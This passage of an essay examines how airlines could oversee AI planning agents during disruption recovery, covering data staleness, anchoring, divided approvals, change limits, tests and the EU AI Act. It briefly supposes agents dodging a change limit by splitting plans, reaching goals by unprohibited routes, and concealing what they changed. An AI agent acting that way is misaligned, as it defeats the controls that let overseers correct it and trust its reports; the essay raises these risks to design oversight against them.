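A strict halt could have switched off planning for Southwest's whole network on 24 December. The halt would do less harm if it applied only to flights whose crews the airline couldn't locate, and only after the agent had tried to find them. A recent timestamp can also mislead. If someone copies yesterday's repair estimate into a new form, the entry looks current even though the mechanic's judgment is a day old, so the agent should track when someone last checked each fact.

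Plans also go out of date while people are checking them. Airways points out that each desk has to assess a compatible version of the plan and then receive any later changes. If the crew scheduler approved version 3 and the aircraft changed in version 4, the agent should treat the earlier approval as void, even though this means people sometimes have to check almost the same plan twice.

### Asking people before showing them the plan

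The experiments with pilots suggest that people who see a computer's plan first may examine the alternatives less carefully. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers*, Akhtar, a flight operations supervisor in Doha, raises the same concern about dispatchers, asking whether AI recommendations will anchor their first view of a situation. Akhtar found little published evidence on how dispatchers use AI predictions in practice.

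An agent could ask for the controller's view before showing its proposal. Asking for a complete plan would take too long, but a narrow question might be enough, such as how long the controller expects the repair to take. If the answer differs a lot from the estimate in the database, the agent can treat that estimate as doubtful before anyone has seen a proposal. The airline can also check the controller's prediction later to help test whether its controllers know something the data lack.

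Controllers at an airline like SWISS accept far too many changes a day to think independently about each one, so the airline has to choose which ones they should think through themselves. Sensible choices are decisions that are expensive or hard to undo. A small random sample of routine decisions is also sensible, because a plan based on a wrong but ordinary-looking number won't stand out.

This measure has the weakest evidence. In the Weasel experiment, some people who had planned first still copied an omission from the computer's list. Under pressure, controllers may also enter whatever number is on the screen, and the agent would then count the database's figure as independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) models this kind of double counting. Asking controllers where their estimate came from and whether they have spoken to the mechanic would reduce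 it.

### Who approves each action

On the flight from Dallas to Miami, the people who could change the route lacked the dispatcher's weather information. An AI planning agent could cause the same problem on a larger scale if one person approved its whole plan. For example, an operations controller who accepts a plan with 33 changes may know a lot about the aircraft but little about the crews.

The airline could instead require approval only for certain kinds of action. The agent might draft messages and compare options without approval, while the crew scheduler approves any change to someone's day off and the maintenance desk approves moving a task. In the United States, the captain and dispatcher must still sign for the flight. People working elsewhere can state in advance what they will accept, as airlines do when they exempt certain flights from low altitudes near New York. The agent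 can then choose among those options without asking again.

Divided approval is slow. If four desks check a plan one after another and each takes five minutes, the plan is 20 minutes old when the last desk finishes. If each desk has a 10 percent chance of objecting, about a third of plans have to be revised and checked again. Each desk may also protect its own part of the schedule at the expense of the whole, so the operations controller needs the final word on cost, though not on safety or crew rules.

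Staff may hand over some tasks more readily than others. Akhtar cites a study in which air traffic controllers preferred to handle short-term actions themselves and were more willing to delegate longer-term planning. At SWISS, too, the measured savings came from improving later schedules, for which controllers had more time.

### Limiting the number of changes

An agent that acts through other software can make changes faster than people can follow them. Southwest and Delta both lost track of their crews when a storm and a computer crash, respectively, caused changes faster than the airlines could process them. An agent that kept improving its plan could add to such a backlog of changes.

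A limit would keep the agent from making changes faster than the slowest step can handle them. Say crew schedulers can handle 60 changes an hour and the storm requires 45. That leaves 15 an hour for the agent. A plan with 100 optional changes would take almost seven hours to carry out, and the situation would change long before then. A plan with 20 changes would take 80 minutes and may be better, even if its projected savings are smaller. The crew solver at SWISS already does something similar by adding a small penalty for every change.

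The number of changes is a crude measure of risk. Cancelling one flight can matter more than moving 50 aircraft to other gates, and an agent could stay under the limit by dividing a large plan into small ones. The limit could also block the right decision. When Southwest cancelled two-thirds of its flights, it made a huge change but reduced the number that followed. People therefore need the authority to lift the limit, and the agent should count the later changes that a plan will cause or prevent.

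Changes that depend on each other also have to take effect together. If a controller stops the agent after it has swapped two aircraft but not their crews, the half-finished plan may be worse than either the old one or the new one.

### Reasons for overrides and practice without the agent

Flyways already prompts Alaska's dispatchers to explain why they reject a route. An agent could also use the explanation immediately. If the controller writes "this crew won't make it, the hotel bus is late", the agent could add the delay and search for another plan. The controller would then be correcting an input and leaving the recalculation to the software. There is some evidence for this division of work from the spare-parts merchants, who raised profits by adjusting a forecast and leaving the stock calculation to an algorithm.

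Recording reasons for overrides takes time, and staff in a hurry will write "operational reasons". If the airline uses the records to judge staff, staff may override the agent less often or give only explanations unlikely to draw criticism. Developers who train the agent on these records risk teaching it the staff's habits along with their knowledge.

Practicing without the agent matters because the agent may fail on the worst day. Akhtar summarizes guidance on the serious hazard that arises when AI support disappears, the workload suddenly rises and staff have lost track of the situation. Controllers who mainly approve plans may also lose the skill they need to judge them, and major storms are too rare for ordinary work to maintain that skill.

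Four half-day sessions a year for 100 people would take about 1,600 hours, roughly one employee's working year. Most of that time should go to practicing how to decide early which flights to cancel, find lost crews, and recognize when the agent's information about the network is wrong, rather than to redoing the agent's work by hand. Southwest's schedulers tried to rebuild crew assignments with pencil and paper, and training could not have made that fast enough. Some sessions could include a deliberately bad proposal with a fluent explanation.

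### Testing an agent on missing facts

Before giving an agent any authority, an airline could test how it behaves when it lacks an important fact. Analysts would take past disruptions in which a controller supplied a decisive fact, remove that fact from the data, and have the agent plan. They would count how often it asks the right question and how often it presents a confident plan instead. The test also needs cases in which nothing is missing, since otherwise an agent could score perfectly by asking about everything. The airline would need to test each agent on about 80 cases with a missing fact to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing one that asks the right question 60 percent of the time from one that does so 80 percent of the time.

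Testing the agent alone isn't enough, because people who overrate their own information may make a good system perform worse. For that reason, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recommended automating the cases where an AI is confident. This is safe only if the agent's confidence falls when facts are missing, and the test would show whether it does.

In Chicago, drivers were less likely to follow an instruction the further it departed from the schedule, and those who ignored instructions tended to be more senior. Some may have been protecting their breaks. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that refusals can also be a sign of faults in the tool, such as telling a bus to wait where it would block traffic. An airline that tested an agent only with its controllers would not learn how crews and ground staff respond to its plans.

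### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

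Most recovery agents probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not repairing airline schedules. The Act's provisions on aviation products mainly cover drones and security equipment, and leave the details to aviation law.

Crew scheduling is harder to classify, because the list includes systems that allocate work based on a person's behavior or personal traits. An agent that matches crews to flights by license, location and legal hours probably isn't covered, but one that uses past behavior to predict who will give up a day off or call in sick probably is. Jeppesen ForeFlight says its system can consider fatigue, so whether the system is covered may depend on whether it calculates fatigue from the roster or from data about the individual.

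Even where Article 14 applies, it is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a plan that strands passengers overnight at great expense may threaten none of these. The article also requires that people can reject an output, but this alone wouldn't have helped Southwest's schedulers, who lacked the information to replace it. Article 14 comes closest to requiring two of the measures above, a way to stop the agent and training against overreliance. It has no specific requirements for the age of data or a fast way to enter new facts.

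### The case for fewer approvals

Every approval takes time, and approving changes out of habit delays the recovery without protecting it. Tired controllers already overlook good solutions late in a long disruption, and they will probably miss bad changes too if they have to approve hundreds of them.

Requiring human approval is worthwhile only if reviewers catch enough bad proposals. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are bad and would cost 10,000 each. If the delay from review costs an average of 100 per proposal and reviewers never reject a good one, reviewing every proposal costs 100,000. Reviewers must then catch more than 10 of the 20 bad proposals for approval to save money.

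| Policy | Bad proposals caught | Loss prevented | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert staff review all 1,000 | 16 of 20 | 160,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Tired staff review all 1,000 | 6 of 20 | 60,000 | 100,000 | −40,000 |
| Staff review the 200 riskiest, which include 15 bad ones | 9 of 15 | 90,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |

Reviewing everything loses money once people catch fewer than half of the bad proposals. Reviewing a selection does best here, even though the staff are not fully alert. This supports management by exception for small, reversible changes and management by permission for a few large ones. Selective review assumes that the airline can tell which proposals are risky, but a proposal based on a false repair time of one hour doesn't look risky.

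Better data could make some oversight unnecessary. An airline that recorded how long repairs actually take at each airport would need fewer calls to mechanics. But such projects are slow. Oliver Wyman's *Airlines need more than new tech to cut disruption impacts* says that large operational technology programs take 18 months to 10 years, and that many airlines have underinvested in the data that advanced tools require. The consultancy, which also reviewed Southwest's collapse, argues that clear decision rights and workflows matter as much as software. It sells advice on these things, but the airline cases support its argument.

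Agents strengthen the objection because they can collect information themselves. During Southwest's collapse, crews waited for hours on the phone to report where they were. An agent could have messaged thousands of them at once to ask for their location and how many hours they could still work. It could have updated the records within minutes, and sending every answer through a human scheduler first would have protected nobody.

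This would mean people no longer had to relay facts, which they did badly at Southwest because there were too few of them. It would help less with matters of judgment, such as how many postponed maintenance tasks are too many. It might also change the answers people give, since a flight attendant may give up a day off for a scheduler who has done them favors but ignore an automated request that went to 200 colleagues.

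### Where the airline lessons may not apply

Airlines are a good place to supervise a planning agent. Controllers are experienced, US dispatchers are licensed and can refuse to release a flight, and everyone knows by evening whether the plan worked. When an agent plans a company's purchases or rewrites its software, the supervisor may never have done the job by hand, may learn of a mistake months later, and may not be clearly responsible for it.

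Measures that rely on a supervisor's expertise lose much of their value when the supervisor has little. Asking supervisors for their own assessment first is pointless if they have none, and letting them override the agent may do more harm than good. Limiting the number of changes, or halting the agent when data are old, requires less expertise while the agent is running. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and a purchasing department may have no past disruptions from which to estimate them.

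The feedback airline controllers get is also less complete than it looks. They learn whether a flight was late but not what the plan they rejected would have cost, and they rarely get to practice handling a major storm. Organizations with slower feedback should expect to learn even less from experience, so they have more reason to test an agent on prepared cases before relying on it.

Airline planning is also unusually well defined. A flight needs an aircraft, a legal crew and a slot, and a solver can check all of these. But an agent with broad access to a company's software may find ways to reach its goal that nobody thought to prohibit, and that a solver therefore wouldn't check for.

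The airline software failed because of wrong data, missing options and poor cost estimates, but it could not deliberately mislead the people supervising it. The measures above largely assume that an AI agent accurately reports what information it has, what it has changed and why. If an agent might conceal any of these, the airline would need records that the agent cannot alter and checks that do not rely on its reports.
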